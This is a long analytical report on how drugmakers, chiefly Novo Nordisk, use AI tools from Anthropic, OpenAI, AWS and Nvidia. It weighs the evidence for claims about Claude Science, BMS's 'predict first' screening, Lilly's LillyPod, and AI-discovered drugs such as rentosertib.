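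Claude Science might do better than these scores suggest. Shaked and Nagisetty tested it without its reviewer agent and without internet access, so the agents couldn't consult databases. Anthropic has also released newer models since Opus 5. But the agents had an exact description of what each step should produce, which a scientist looking for a new target often lacks.

Anthropic has run its own test inside Claude Science on a different task, described in *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026). Two Claude models designed small proteins, called minibinders, to attach to 15 target proteins. Claude chose where on each target the minibinders should attach, ran specialised protein models to produce designs, and picked which designs to make. Staff approved access requests and kept the computers running but gave no scientific advice. Two outside companies, Adaptyv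 Bio and Twist Bioscience, then made the proteins and measured whether they bound.

Of 1,320 designs, 354 bound, covering 14 of the 15 targets. The success rate was 22 to 35%, depending on the model and set-up, compared with 10 to 15% in typical projects. This is stronger evidence than the users' accounts because laboratories measured the outcome and Anthropic also reported failures. None of the 90 designs for maltose-binding protein, a bacterial protein with a smooth surface, was a confirmed success. Mythos Preview, the more capable of the two models, also failed on TNFα, an important target in inflammatory disease, but Opus 4.8 succeeded.

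The comparison with typical projects is looser. Anthropic calculated the 10 to 15% from a public database of other people's designs, which didn't necessarily have the same targets or resources. In a 48-hour session, Claude could use up to 12,500 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips, equivalent to about 260 chips running continuously. Researchers had also studied most of the targets extensively. Anthropic compared some results with entries to public design contests, and pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task* points out that Claude had access to the entries in four of the six contests, though with instructions not to start from existing binders.

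One target, GDF-8 (also called myostatin), limits muscle growth, and several drugmakers want to block it so that patients on weight-loss drugs lose less muscle. Claude designed binders for its inactive form. The data for the active form were inconclusive because the protein clumped together.

Even a binder that attaches tightly to its target may have no useful effect. Anthropic acknowledges that binding is only the first step toward a medicine and that minibinders are not a standard type of drug. The test also used targets that had already been chosen, so it doesn't show whether Claude can choose them.

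In Anthropic's other, more routine test, Opus 5 received raw instrument files from a contract laboratory and had to determine a compound's structure and purity. It finished in 23 minutes and put the purity at 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's 96.33%. It initially reported that four peaks had disappeared from a measurement, then checked its work and corrected the number to two. The laboratory's full report took four days, but most of that was probably waiting, since its records show only about two minutes of hands-on work per spectrum for one of the two methods. The test covered one sample, too few to estimate how often Claude would get such an analysis wrong.

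### Anthropic's own drug programme

On the day it launched Claude Science, Anthropic also said it would look for drugs of its own. Kartal Allen (2026) reports in *Anthropic debuts AI-driven pharma R&D tool, Claude Science* that the programme will focus on neglected diseases and that Anthropic wants to learn from experience how to build better tools for drugmakers. By late October, Anthropic had started work on rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy, according to its *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026). It was also working closely with six other organisations that develop medicines, including Bristol Myers Squibb.

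Anthropic argues that the best way to find the bottlenecks is to "get deeply involved in real drug programs" (quoted in Udinmwen's *Anthropic’s Claude slashes pharmaceutical document review times by 89%* (2026)). There is a good technical case for this. In a talk covered by SynBioBeta's *Anthropic Is Hiring Biologists, Building Wet Labs, and Betting Big* (2026), Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of life sciences, said that biology, unlike mathematics or code, often has no single clear source of truth to train a model on. A company that runs its own drug projects learns which of Claude's suggestions fail in the laboratory, and drugmakers rarely publish such failures.

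Anthropic bought Coefficient Bio, a young biotech company, reportedly for about $400 million in stock. It has also built a laboratory for physical experiments near San Francisco, which a spokesperson said is not specifically for drug discovery. Anthropic has not taken on human trials, the slowest and most expensive part of drug development.

Anthropic's drug programme may lead some customers to see the company as a competitor. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report, cites two anonymous people familiar with the work who said that Anthropic faces a trust problem because customers may worry that it will learn from their competing work. The report does not establish that any particular customer objected. Novo signed its agreement eleven weeks after Anthropic announced the programme, so the prospect of competition evidently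 did not deter it.

For now the two companies' projects barely overlap. Muscular dystrophy is far from Novo's main business, and Kauderer-Abrams has said Anthropic will work in areas that traditional drugmakers find financially unattractive. But methods that work for a rare disease can often be used for a common one, and Anthropic could later choose more profitable diseases. Narasimhan's seat on the board could also concern Novo, since Novartis sells heart medicines and Novo is developing some.

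Anthropic's commercial terms forbid it to train models on customers' content unless the customer agrees, and they let the customer own the results. Anthropic also says that its staff may read stored conversations only for specific reasons, such as a security incident. These rules protect what Novo's scientists type into Claude Science, but they offer less protection in the joint research, where Anthropic's staff may learn directly from Novo's scientists which approaches work and which have failed. The unpublished contract may limit how Anthropic uses that knowledge.

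## Novo's agreements with OpenAI and Amazon Web Services

Anthropic was the third American technology company to sign a broad AI agreement with Novo in 2026. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, signed one in April, and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, signed one in August. Both agreements cover drug discovery, and Novo gave much the same reason for all three, which was to get medicines to patients faster.

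### Why Novo wants speed

Novo launched Wegovy, the first highly effective GLP-1 injection for weight loss, in the United States in 2021. Lilly followed with Zepbound in late 2023 and has since overtaken Novo. The Daily Upside reported that, by Lilly's own figures, Lilly held 57.9% of the market for this class of drugs in the third quarter of 2025 and Novo held 41.7%. The gap in sales widened again in the second quarter of 2026 (Roy and Sunny, *Lilly beats estimates on resilient demand for injectable GLP-1 drugs*). By November, Lilly was growing by 39% and forecasting sales of up to $92 billion for the year, and three of its drugs together outsold everything Novo makes (AktienCheck, *Eli Lilly gegen Novo Nordisk*, 2026). Novo expects its 2026 sales to be within 2% of the previous year's, excluding currency effects.

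Sales in Novo's obesity business rose 22% in the third quarter, according to APA's *Wegovy-Nachfrage treibt Novo Nordisk Gewinn an* (2026). Total sales rose only 4%, so the rest of the company, mainly diabetes drugs, must have done much worse. The new pill version of Wegovy brought in about 5.4 billion kroner, or 7% of total sales.

Pills are the one part of the market where Novo is clearly ahead. Doustdar put Novo's share of GLP-1 pills at 90% in Reuters' *Novo CEO says obesity market won’t be winner-take-all battle with Lilly* (2026). Huxiu's *GLP-1口服片剂市场* (2026) gives a similar figure from prescription data, with Novo at 86.5% of American prescriptions in the week to 10 July and Lilly's pill, Foundayo, at 13.5%.

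Novo may not have lost its lead through slowness. Wegovy launched more than two years before Zepbound, but Novo repeatedly failed to make enough of it, and Zepbound works better. In a head-to-head trial that Lilly paid for, patients lost 20.2% of their weight over 72 weeks on Zepbound's active substance and 13.7% on Wegovy's.

Novo was again first with the pills, by about three months, but this time its drug also looks slightly stronger. Patients lost 13.6% of their weight on the Wegovy pill and 12% on Foundayo, though these results come from separate trials, so the comparison is rough. Insurance also helped Novo, because CVS, which runs the largest American manager of drug benefits, kept Lilly's GLP-1 drugs off its preferred list until the end of June 2026. Being first seems to help most when the drug is at least as good as the next one, so an AI tool that saved Novo a year would probably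 be worth less to it than one that helped it find a better drug than Lilly's.

Doustdar told Reuters that he wants a range of obesity drugs for different patients, much as Novo sells half of the world's insulin under 12 brands. That would take more new drugs than relying on one bestseller.

Novo also wants to depend less on obesity and diabetes. But two of its candidates disappointed in trials shortly before the AWS announcement, according to pharmaphorum's *Novo Nordisk partners Amazon on London AI hub*. One was monlunabant, a weight-loss drug that blocks the CB1 receptor, as rimonabant did. The other was ziltivekimab, for heart and kidney disease. Novo later wrote off 4.6 billion kroner on ziltivekimab, according to Novo Nordisk's *Novo raises full-year outlook on continued GLP-1 momentum*.

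### The OpenAI agreement

The OpenAI agreement of 14 April 2026 is the broadest of the three. Novo will use OpenAI's models across the company, from drug discovery to manufacturing, distribution and sales, and OpenAI will help train Novo's staff, who then numbered about 68,800. Novo Nordisk (2026) said it would start with pilot programmes in research, manufacturing and commercial operations, "with full integration by the end of 2026". Bloomberg Law's *Novo Taps OpenAI to Speed Development of New Obesity Drugs* (2026) noted that Novo did not disclose what it would pay.

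For research, Novo said it would use the models to analyse complex datasets and identify promising drug candidates. Two days later OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, its first model built for biology, and named Novo among the early collaborators. Other drugmakers, including Amgen and Moderna, were also named, so the model alone gives Novo no advantage over them. Digital Health Insights' *Novo Nordisk’s OpenAI deal reaches far beyond drug discovery* (2026) called drug discovery the least defined part of the agreement, because Novo had not named any research programme or disease for which it would use GPT-Rosalind.

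OpenAI has published test results for an updated version in OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* (2026). They compare it with GPT-5.5, the general model whose abilities it builds on:

| OpenAI's test | What it covers | GPT-Rosalind | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedChemBench | Medicinal chemistry, such as predicting a compound's potency or toxicity | 27.5% | 25.1% |
| GeneBench | Long analyses of genetic and other biological data | 21.6% | 20.4% |
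| LabWorkBench | How changes to a laboratory procedure affect its outcome | 63.2% | 55.8% |

Specialising the model helped a little with chemistry and genetics and more with laboratory procedures. OpenAI designed these tests to be hard, so a model that scores 27.5% could still be useful to a chemist. But a chemist with questions this difficult should expect many poor answers.

The more routine parts of the agreement may produce results sooner. Digital Health Insights describes how Novo could connect a model to its own software so that demand forecasts feed into factory schedules. Novo often ran short of semaglutide, so even a modest improvement in scheduling could be worth a lot.

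The same article cites Moderna as an example for staff training. More than 80% of Moderna's employees adopted an assistant built on OpenAI's models, and staff made over 750 assistants of their own in about two months. These numbers measure use of the tools, and Moderna could have reached them without saving much time.

### The AWS agreement and earlier work with Nvidia

On 10 August, AWS became Novo's preferred cloud provider, its first choice for computing power and data storage. The two companies also created a joint hub at Novo's existing site in London, where AWS engineers and scientists work alongside Novo's researchers. The AWS staff come from a $1 billion programme that places specialists with customers, according to pharmaphorum.

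Novo Nordisk (2026) said the hub's purpose was to "compress the path from drug target to first human dose". This aim is narrower than those in the other two announcements and easier to check. Novo knows when it chose each target and when the first volunteer took the resulting drug, so it can compare how long new and old projects took. The aim doesn't cover human trials, which take up most of the development time.

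Novo named three Amazon services: Amazon Bio Discovery, an application for drug research; Amazon Bedrock, which gives companies access to AI models from several makers; and Bedrock's AgentCore, which lets them run AI agents. Novo plans to use the services to identify targets, design drugs, and connect genetic, imaging and clinical data so that early findings can shape later trials. For example, if the genetic data suggested that a drug would work mainly in people with a certain variant, Novo could recruit those people for Phase 2.

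Claude is one of the models on Bedrock, so Novo can use it through AWS as well as through Anthropic. Amazon is also a large investor in Anthropic. Novo's agreements with AWS and Anthropic therefore partly support each other.

Novo's work with Nvidia began earlier and is closer to basic research. In June 2025 the two companies agreed to use Gefion, a Danish supercomputer for AI that the Novo Nordisk Foundation, Novo's controlling owner, largely paid for. Nvidia's press release, which the blog Awesome Capital (2025) reposted, gave more scientific detail than any of the three announcements in 2026. Novo's researchers planned to:

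- use models trained on data from single cells to predict how cells respond to a drug candidate
- design models that propose molecules with the properties of a usable drug
- build language models from scientific literature to find links between genes, proteins and diseases.

The last of these is close to what Novo now wants from Claude. Claude Science can also use biology models through Nvidia's software, so the Nvidia work could contribute to the newer agreement.

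### Where the agreements overlap

| | OpenAI | AWS | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 14 April 2026 | 10 August 2026 | 16 September 2026 |
| Scope | Whole company, including staff training | Drug discovery, cloud computing, general operations | Drug discovery, selected R&D workflows, software development |
| Named tools | GPT-Rosalind (named by OpenAI two days later) | Amazon Bio Discovery, Bedrock, AgentCore | Claude models, Claude Science |
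| Deadline | Full integration by the end of 2026 | None given | None given |
| Disclosed financial terms | None | None | None |

Novo expects its work with Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon Web Services to speed up drug discovery. GPT-Rosalind and Claude Science compete most directly. OpenAI's add-ons and Claude Science both search for evidence, run genetic analyses and record where each result came from. A Novo scientist could reasonably use either to rank 20 obesity genes.

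Novo hasn't described a division of labour among the three companies. Plausibly, AWS supplies the computing, OpenAI handles everyday office and factory work, and Anthropic takes on difficult research problems and software, but Novo explicitly included drug discovery in the OpenAI agreement.

Novo also has AI agreements with smaller companies, some with published values. It could pay Deep Apple Therapeutics up to $812 million for new drugs for heart and metabolic disease, according to EMARKETER. An expanded agreement with Valo Health, which the trade publication GEN covered in January 2025, is worth up to $4.6 billion. In agreements like these, most of the money usually depends on drug candidates reaching agreed milestones, so the supplier shares the risk of failure. Nothing public suggests that OpenAI, AWS or Anthropic shares that risk.

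Novo is still adding partners. On 18 November, nference, a company that analyses medical records, announced that it would combine such records with Novo's trial data to study outcomes beyond weight loss, according to EconoTimes' *Novo Nordisk and nference Plan AI Research Into Cardiometabolic Disease* (2026).

### One supplier or several

EMARKETER argues that having several suppliers gives Novo access to different models and data, and leaves it free to favour whatever works best. This is a good argument because published benchmarks are a poor guide to how well a model will handle Novo's own problems. Novo could run a better test by taking 50 old questions from its files, such as which of five compounds turned out to be toxic in rats, and checking whether GPT-Rosalind or Claude answers more of them correctly. The results would have to be unpublished, since published ones might be in either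 model's training data, but Novo has plenty of unpublished results from a century of making drugs.

An alternative also helps Novo bargain. OpenAI's published prices for GPT-Rosalind took effect on 5 October, and Novo can resist a later increase more easily if its scientists already know another tool. Novo would be less exposed if a supplier withdrew a model, or if Anthropic's own drug programme moved closer to Novo's business.

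The drawbacks are less visible. Two teams can unknowingly build the same workflow with different tools. Staff have to learn more systems, and where regulators inspect the work, Novo has to show that each system is reliable.

Data can also be scattered across systems. For example, if a team in Denmark recorded a failed experiment in Claude Science and an agent in London searched only the data on AWS, the London team might repeat the experiment. Keeping the data in one place where every model can read it would avoid much of such repetition. Choosing a preferred cloud provider may help Novo do that.

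It will also be hard to tell which tool caused an improvement. Anthropic and MongoDB both already take credit for the time that NovoScribe saves. In August, Novo said its work with AWS had shortened clinical documentation time, which is probably the same saving.

Credit for a new drug would be even harder to assign. If scientists found its target with GPT-Rosalind, designed it with Amazon Bio Discovery and analysed the data with Claude, all three suppliers could claim to have helped bring it to trials a year early. Novo's merger of its research and development functions might have saved the year instead. To separate these effects, Novo would have to assign similar projects to different tools more or less at random, but it has few drug projects at any one time, and they differ greatly.

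Using several suppliers seems sensible for now, because nobody yet knows which tool is best at choosing drug targets, and some duplicated software work probably costs much less than a failure like ziltivekimab. But Novo gets much of the benefit only if it compares the tools systematically, and it has not said whether it does.

### Progress towards the end-of-2026 deadline

By early December 2026, less than a month before the deadline, neither Novo nor OpenAI appears to have announced that the integration was complete. Digital Health Insights reported in June that pilots were under way. When OpenAI updated GPT-Rosalind, Mishal Patel, who leads AI in Novo's R&D, welcomed "the opportunity to explore" how the model could support drug discovery. His wording suggests the research part was still at an early stage. OpenAI kept GPT-Rosalind in a research preview until 11 September, so Novo had less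 than four months to use the full release before the deadline.

Novo never defined "full integration", so it could declare success on almost any basis. It could give every employee an account and a training course in eight months, but rebuilding how factories plan production or how chemists choose compounds would take much longer. In the AWS announcement, Novo said that the AWS collaboration had helped more than 25,000 employees, over a third of its workforce, to be more productive. This is the closest thing to a usage figure, but Novo didn't explain how it measured this, and the figure doesn't cover OpenAI's tools.

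### The September strategy day and the share price

At the London investor day on 21 September, Novo Nordisk set out these goals alongside its target for multi-blockbusters:

- at least five Phase 3 programmes in obesity and diabetes by 2030, and at least five in other diseases
- more than 60 million patients by 2030
- sales growth in line with other large drugmakers between 2026 and 2030
- more than 150 billion kroner of sales in 2035 from drugs now in its pipeline or added later.

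The 2035 figure is nearly half of Novo's current annual sales. It is risk-adjusted, meaning that Novo multiplies each drug's expected sales by its chance of success. A drug with potential sales of 40 billion kroner and a one-in-four chance of approval adds 10 billion. The Phase 3 targets are easier to meet than they look, because they include existing programmes and count any programme that either enters or completes the phase. Novo described all these ambitions as "inherently uncertain" and separate from its financial forecasts.

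The published highlights include no target for AI. Any drug that scientists discover with the new tools would probably arrive too late to add much to the 2035 figure.

Novo's shares fell 7.7% on the day and 10.4% by Wednesday's close, to their lowest level since April, according to B.T.'s *Novo-aktien fortsætter nedtur efter opdateret strategi* (2026). Analysts and investors wanted more concrete targets and worried about growth in the weight-loss business. B.T. does not mention the Anthropic agreement as a cause, and there is no evidence that it contributed.

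Other recent moves in the share price also had more to do with trials and sales. In August the shares fell after a research disappointment and Wegovy pill sales below analysts' expectations (Jensen, *Lilly climbs, Novo falls as obesity drug battle intensifies*, 2026). On 4 November they rose 4.5% when Novo raised its forecast for the year, partly because its drugs were doing better outside the United States (Dow Jones, *Novo Nordisk Lifts Outlook as Rollout of Wegovy Weight-Loss Pill Continues*, 2026).

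The day after the London event, Doustdar acknowledged that Novo had to rebuild investors' trust by delivering better results. He said the industry works on long timescales and that the share price shouldn't decide the strategy.

On 17 November, Doustdar called for Novo to become the world's fastest drug developer. Novo might measure this from the choice of a target to the first human dose, as in the AWS agreement, or from the first dose to approval. Outsiders can check only the second with much confidence, because public registries list when trials start and finish, while companies rarely say when they chose a target. A fair comparison with Lilly would also need several drugs from each company for similar diseases, since a trial that counts heart attacks takes years longer than one that measures weight.

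## How Bristol Myers Squibb and Eli Lilly use AI

Bristol Myers Squibb (BMS), an American drugmaker best known for cancer and heart medicines, signed an agreement with Anthropic on 20 May 2026, four months before Novo did. Eli Lilly, Novo's main rival, has invested more in its own computers and models. Both companies have said much more about how they use AI than about what it has achieved.

### How BMS screens compounds before making them

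BMS calls its method "predict first". Software estimates how a compound will behave, and the chemists make only the compounds with a good forecast. A round of this work goes roughly as follows:

1. The team starts from a compound that already acts on the target, and software generates variants of it.
2. Models predict how well each variant will work and whether it is likely to cause safety problems. In this kind of work they usually also predict how well it dissolves and how fast the liver breaks it down.
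3. Software combines the predictions into a ranking and removes variants that miss the requirements.
4. Chemists make the best few and test them, and the results inform the next round.

Five years ago, Schrödinger, which supplies software to BMS, could generate about 100 billion variants of one starting compound in a weekly cycle, one of its executives told Drug Discovery and Development. It then filtered them with increasingly accurate methods until about 50 remained for chemists to make. BMS may work on a different scale.

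Ranking compounds on several properties at once can change which one comes first. Suppose a drug needs five properties. Compound A has a 95% chance of having each of the first four but only a 10% chance of having the fifth, while compound B has an 80% chance of having each of the five. If the chances are independent, B has about a 33% chance of having all five and A has about 8%, although a chemist who looked mainly at the first four would choose A.

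BMS had this sort of problem with a drug for sickle cell disease. Mike Ellis, who leads its discovery and development sciences, told PharmaVoice that the properties the team wanted were spread across five molecules, and improving one property would make another worse. The project had been stuck for months when BMS brought in more computational scientists and models, and the team solved the problem within weeks. This is a single example that Ellis chose, and the extra staff may have helped as much as the models.

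At the Claude Science launch in June, BMS's chief executive, Chris Boerner, said that AI now screens all of the company's small-molecule candidates and a large share of its large-molecule candidates before they reach the laboratory, according to MedCity News. Small molecules are compounds like those in most pills, and large molecules are mostly proteins such as antibodies. PharmaVoice gives slightly narrower figures. It reports that all small-molecule programmes are set up for "predict first", up from 5% in 2021, as are nearly half of large-molecule experiments.

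These numbers show that BMS uses the method routinely, but they don't measure how accurate its predictions are. If a model ranks a good compound too low, chemists won't make it or discover the mistake. BMS could check by making and testing a random sample of low-ranked compounds, but it has not published such a test. Even an accurate prediction of a compound's properties doesn't show that its target is the right one.

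### What Claude adds at BMS

Predict first began years before the agreement with Anthropic, so its results provide little evidence about Claude. Bristol Myers Squibb (2026) said it would give Claude to more than 30,000 employees, many more than Novo has mentioned. Its engineers will use Claude Code to write software, and Claude will connect to the company's internal records.

BMS was more tentative about research. It said it would "evaluate the potential" of Claude agents to search decades of its scientific and clinical data and help find drug targets. It used the same wording for trial reports, manufacturing records and sales. BMS therefore seems to have been at about the same stage in research in May as Novo was in September.

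BMS also uses other suppliers and builds its own models. In July it bought a second large computing system from Nvidia for drug discovery and development, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Bristol Myers buys Nvidia's latest AI computing system for drug research* (2026). Erin Davis, a BMS vice president, said that the existing system was "saturated", partly because of large-scale predictions about large molecules, and that the new one would be open to every scientist. According to Nvidia's *Bristol Myers Squibb Building Life Science Industry's Most Advanced AI Factory*, AI already saves BMS's scientists weeks of manual work when they identify targets. Nvidia, which sells the computers, doesn't say how long the work took before.

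### The 30% target

Boerner also said at the launch that BMS aimed to use AI to cut drug development cycle times by 30% and was well on its way to surpassing that target. BMS does not appear to have published how it defines a cycle, how long one used to take or how much time it has saved so far.

How much time a 30% cut saves depends on what "cycle" means. If a cycle is one round of designing, making and testing compounds, and a round takes five weeks, the cut saves about ten days per round. If it is the full period from Phase 1 to approval, which averages 10.5 years, the cut saves more than three years.

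AllInvestView's *Bristol-Myers Squibb Company*, which summarises the company's calls with investors, lists the 30% target separately from faster identification of lead molecules, the early compounds that chemists then improve. This suggests that the target mainly concerns later work, such as preparing and running trials, rather than the screening described above.

AI may also be only part of BMS's effort to shorten timelines. MarketBeat's *Bristol Myers Squibb Q1 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026) mentions laboratory automation and other measures alongside it. *Bristol Myers research chief to depart in 'evolution' of company's structure* (Jensen, 2026) reports that BMS will merge its research and development departments in January 2027 to speed up decisions. If its projects go faster after that, the merger could be the reason, and the same applies to Novo's own merger.

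In Bristol Myers Squibb's *Q2 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), Boerner said that the agreements with Anthropic and Nvidia would help scientists understand diseases, design and test molecules faster, and decide earlier which programmes to continue. He gave no figure for cycle times in his prepared remarks.

He also announced delays to several important trials. Results for milvexian, a blood thinner, in patients with an irregular heartbeat were pushed back from late 2026 to early 2027. The trial can't finish until enough participants have had a stroke or a similar event, and these were happening more slowly than BMS had predicted. Trials of Cobenfy, a schizophrenia drug, in people with Alzheimer's and psychosis also fell behind. Relapses were slower than expected in one of them, and BMS's strict rules about which patients could join slowed recruitment in two others.

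AI might help find suitable patients sooner, but it can't shorten the wait for strokes or relapses. If BMS's cycle times include Phase 3, that wait counts against the target.

Boerner warned against overselling AI. "We don't want to get over our skis," he said, citing "curing cancer in our lifetime" as an example of a promise the industry should avoid. He was speaking at a supplier's product launch, where he had little pressure to be cautious. His claim about cycle times would be more convincing if he had given a figure.

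### Lilly's computers and models

Lilly's supercomputer, LillyPod, contains 1,016 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra processors, which together can do over nine quintillion calculations a second, according to Nvidia. In January 2026, Lilly and Nvidia also announced a joint laboratory near San Francisco. Nvidia (2026) said the two companies would together invest "up to" $1 billion over five years, although Bloomberg's *Nvidia to Invest $1 Billion in AI Drug Laboratory With Eli Lilly* (2026) attributes the whole sum to Nvidia. The companies haven't explained how they will divide the investment. At most, it averages $200 million a year, or about 0.2% of the sales Lilly expects in 2026.

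In the joint laboratory, the companies plan to connect automated experiments to AI models. Scientists would supervise as the models suggest experiments and the results are used to improve the models.

Lilly is training models on its own data in chemistry, biology, clinical trials and manufacturing. Its chief AI officer, Thomas Fuchs, argues that a model can't learn to do science well from published papers alone because they cover only the experiments that succeeded. He said in Fierce Pharma's *Lilly debuts Nvidia supercomputer with fanfare and focus on escaping traditional pharma* that Lilly has decades of unpublished results, including many failures. The failures are useful because a model trained only on compounds that bind to a target can't easily learn what prevents binding.

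According to Buntz (2026), in *Six months in, Lilly says its supercomputer is starting to change*, a Lilly model proposed a new chemical fragment that improved a promising small molecule, and chemists are now using the fragment against other targets. This is the most specific result so far, but Lilly has not said which molecule the fragment improved or by how much.

Buntz also reports that a productive laboratory team might test about 2,000 ideas per target in a year, while LillyPod lets scientists evaluate billions. These evaluations are predictions, and the team can still test only about 2,000 ideas a year. LillyPod helps if those 2,000 are better than the ones the chemists would have chosen without it.

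Diogo Rau, Lilly's chief information and digital officer, hopes to halve the ten years it usually takes to develop a new drug. He expects this to come from several smaller savings, made by automating trial tasks such as enrolling patients and by improving manufacturing. He told Fierce Pharma that hype was "a serious threat to the research itself", and that the idea of discovering medicines in three months was especially damaging. He expects most of the time savings to come from outside drug discovery, although discovery is the main reason for building LillyPod.

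Lilly also lets smaller biotech companies use some of its models, trained on Lilly's data, through a platform called TuneLab. In return, the companies contribute their own data. An investment analyst quoted in The Irish Times' *Eli Lilly deploys weight-loss cash on 'App Store' for scientists* (2026) said that for AI to work, it would have to "apprentice under successful scientists" for a long time.

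### Training a model or giving it access

When a company trains a model, it adjusts the model's internal numbers until the predictions match the company's measurements. The model can then estimate the properties of a compound that nobody has made. Under Novo's agreement with Anthropic, by contrast, Claude's internal numbers stay the same, and it reads Novo's documents or queries its databases when a scientist asks a question.

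Suppose a chemist wants to know whether a new compound will damage the liver. A model trained on thousands of past liver tests could estimate the risk at 30%, and do the same for a million variants by the next morning. Claude could find an old report in which a similar compound harmed rats, explain the probable cause and point the chemist to the page. The trained model would be much better for ranking many compounds, but Claude's answer would be easier to check.

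Training also needs large amounts of consistent data, powerful computers and specialists. Someone then has to retrain the model to include new results. Claude can use a new result as soon as it is in a database, but it may miss a relevant report, and reading one doesn't make it permanently better at chemistry.

Novo has worked mainly with proteins and peptides, which are shorter chains of the same building blocks, so it probably has fewer small-molecule results than Lilly to train a model on. A general model with access to Novo's records is a sensible place to start for small-molecule drugs, but Novo may have enough data on peptides like semaglutide to train a very good model of its own.

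Companies can combine the two approaches. Claude could run a model trained on Novo's data, just as it runs Boltz-2. Lilly also uses general language models, including Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which it can run on its own machines because Nvidia lets others download it.

Buntz reports that Fuchs described Lilly's approach as "controlling our own destiny" and argued that no private company should limit what drugmakers can research with AI. Novo gives up some of that control by using Claude but avoids much of the cost. No public test appears to have compared the two approaches on the same drug project.

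### Do drugmakers use AI mainly for office work?

Ruberry describes AI as mainly a tool for office work and trial design. Much of what companies have disclosed fits that description, especially their uses of general language models. NovoScribe and a similar system at Merck write trial reports, and BMS's most definite plans for Claude concern software.

BMS also signed two clinical trial agreements in 2026. Evinova, which AstraZeneca founded, will supply AI tools for clinical development (Evinova, 2026). Faro Health will provide software for planning and drafting trial protocols, according to PharmiWeb's *Bristol Myers Squibb partners Faro to advance AI driven trial design* (2026).

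But Ruberry's description leaves out manufacturing. Lilly photographs an injector pen 70 or 80 times in a fraction of a second so that AI can look for defects, and it uses AI extensively to forecast demand. Ruberry's description also understates the role of AI in drug discovery. BMS screens every small-molecule candidate with AI, and Lilly built LillyPod largely for this kind of research. Roche has announced more than 3,500 Nvidia processors, according to Buntz, and PharmaVoice mentions similar prediction work at Pfizer and Amgen.

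These companies are large and like to publicise their AI projects, so smaller drugmakers may use AI less. No survey appears to have measured how drugmakers divide their AI budgets or staff time among these uses. According to the disclosures, AI is already common in drug discovery at several big companies, but they have published very little about whether it gives them better drugs.

### What Novo would have to publish

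| Statement | Company | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI screens all small-molecule candidates | BMS | Company's count of use, not of accuracy |
| Sickle cell project got past a months-long obstacle in weeks | BMS | Company's account of one project |
| AI saves weeks in identifying targets | BMS | Company estimate with no published baseline |
| 30% shorter development cycles | BMS | Target, with no published definition or result |
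| AI improved a promising small molecule | Lilly | Company's account of one unnamed compound |
| Ten years of development cut to five | Lilly | Hope |

Neither company has published a measurement that Novo could use as a benchmark. Novo could do better with a few figures from its own projects:

- The median time between two named points, such as choosing a target and choosing a candidate, for projects before and after it introduced Claude.
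- The number of projects it started and abandoned. Otherwise it could appear faster simply by dropping slow projects and counting the rest.
- How many compounds its chemists made for each candidate. If AI ranks compounds well, this number should fall.
- How often predictions were right, using predictions that scientists recorded before the experiment.

Novo could report the last figure without naming a target or a compound, and could do so within months, since many laboratory tests take days or weeks.

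## Drugs found with AI that have reached human trials

No drug from Novo's work with Anthropic has entered a human trial, and none could have done so this soon. The closest evidence comes from drugs other companies found with earlier kinds of AI. One is now in Phase 3, and another is awaiting a decision from the FDA. These drugs suggest that AI can help design good molecules, but they don't yet show that it is better than scientists at choosing targets.

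Companies use "found with AI" for at least three different claims:

- AI found the target. Software picked out the protein that the drug acts on.
- AI designed the molecule. Software proposed the compound, or did much of the work of improving it.
- AI made success in people more likely. The drug had a better chance in trials than one that scientists would have found without AI.

Proving that AI improves a drug's odds of success takes a comparison of many drugs rather than one success, because many drugs succeed without AI. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026), there is no agreed standard for calling a drug "AI-discovered", so a company can use the term when AI helped with only one step.

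### Rentosertib: an AI-chosen target

Rentosertib is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which scar tissue builds up in the lungs for no known reason. Half of untreated patients die within two to three years. Approved drugs such as pirfenidone and nintedanib slow the disease but don't stop it.

Insilico Medicine, a company that builds AI for drug discovery, chose the target with its PandaOmics software. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how the software scored genes using gene activity in patients' lung tissue, networks of proteins that affect one another, and text from papers, grant applications and trial records. The team also required the target to be a kinase (an enzyme that switches other proteins on or off), suitable for a small-molecule drug, and new to the field. With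 these filters, a kinase called TNIK ranked first.

Earlier research had linked TNIK to several processes that cause scarring, and chemists had already made compounds that block it. One of these compounds had stopped lung cancer cells from undergoing a change that also occurs in scarring. But nobody had studied TNIK as a treatment target in this lung disease, so it is fair to credit AI with finding the target.

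PandaOmics's developers trained it on data from before a certain date, then checked whether it predicted the targets that drugmakers took up later. This shows that the software can predict which targets will interest the industry. Many such targets fail, however, so the test doesn't establish whether PandaOmics finds ones that work.

A second Insilico program, Chemistry42, designed the molecule from published structures of TNIK. The team set it to target the pocket where the enzyme binds ATP and to fill a cavity behind it, which should make the drug less likely to block other kinases. The first compounds bound strongly to TNIK but dissolved poorly, and liver enzymes broke them down too fast. The team fixed these problems through further rounds of design and testing.

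Insilico Medicine took about 18 months to get from the search for a target to a drug candidate. The drug reached human testing about 30 months after the project began, according to *AI Meets IPF*, a Springer Nature Communities post by the trial's researchers. AJMC, a medical news site, reports that the 30 months included the first human tests. Insilico reports that its 22 candidates from 2021 to 2024 took 12 to 18 months on average, against 2.5 to 4 years in traditional drug discovery, but the comparison isn't with similar projects.

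After a Phase 1 trial in 78 healthy volunteers, Insilico ran a Phase 2a trial, a small early version of Phase 2, at 22 sites in China. For 12 weeks, its 71 patients took either a placebo or the drug at 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day, or 60 mg once a day. They could stay on their existing medicines. The trial mainly tested safety, but doctors also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath.

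In a phase 2a trial of rentosertib for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, forced vital capacity, a measure of lung function, rose by an average of 98.4 mL in patients taking 60 mg once a day and fell by 20.3 mL in those on placebo. The result would be impressive if it held up, because the approved drugs only slow the decline in lung function.

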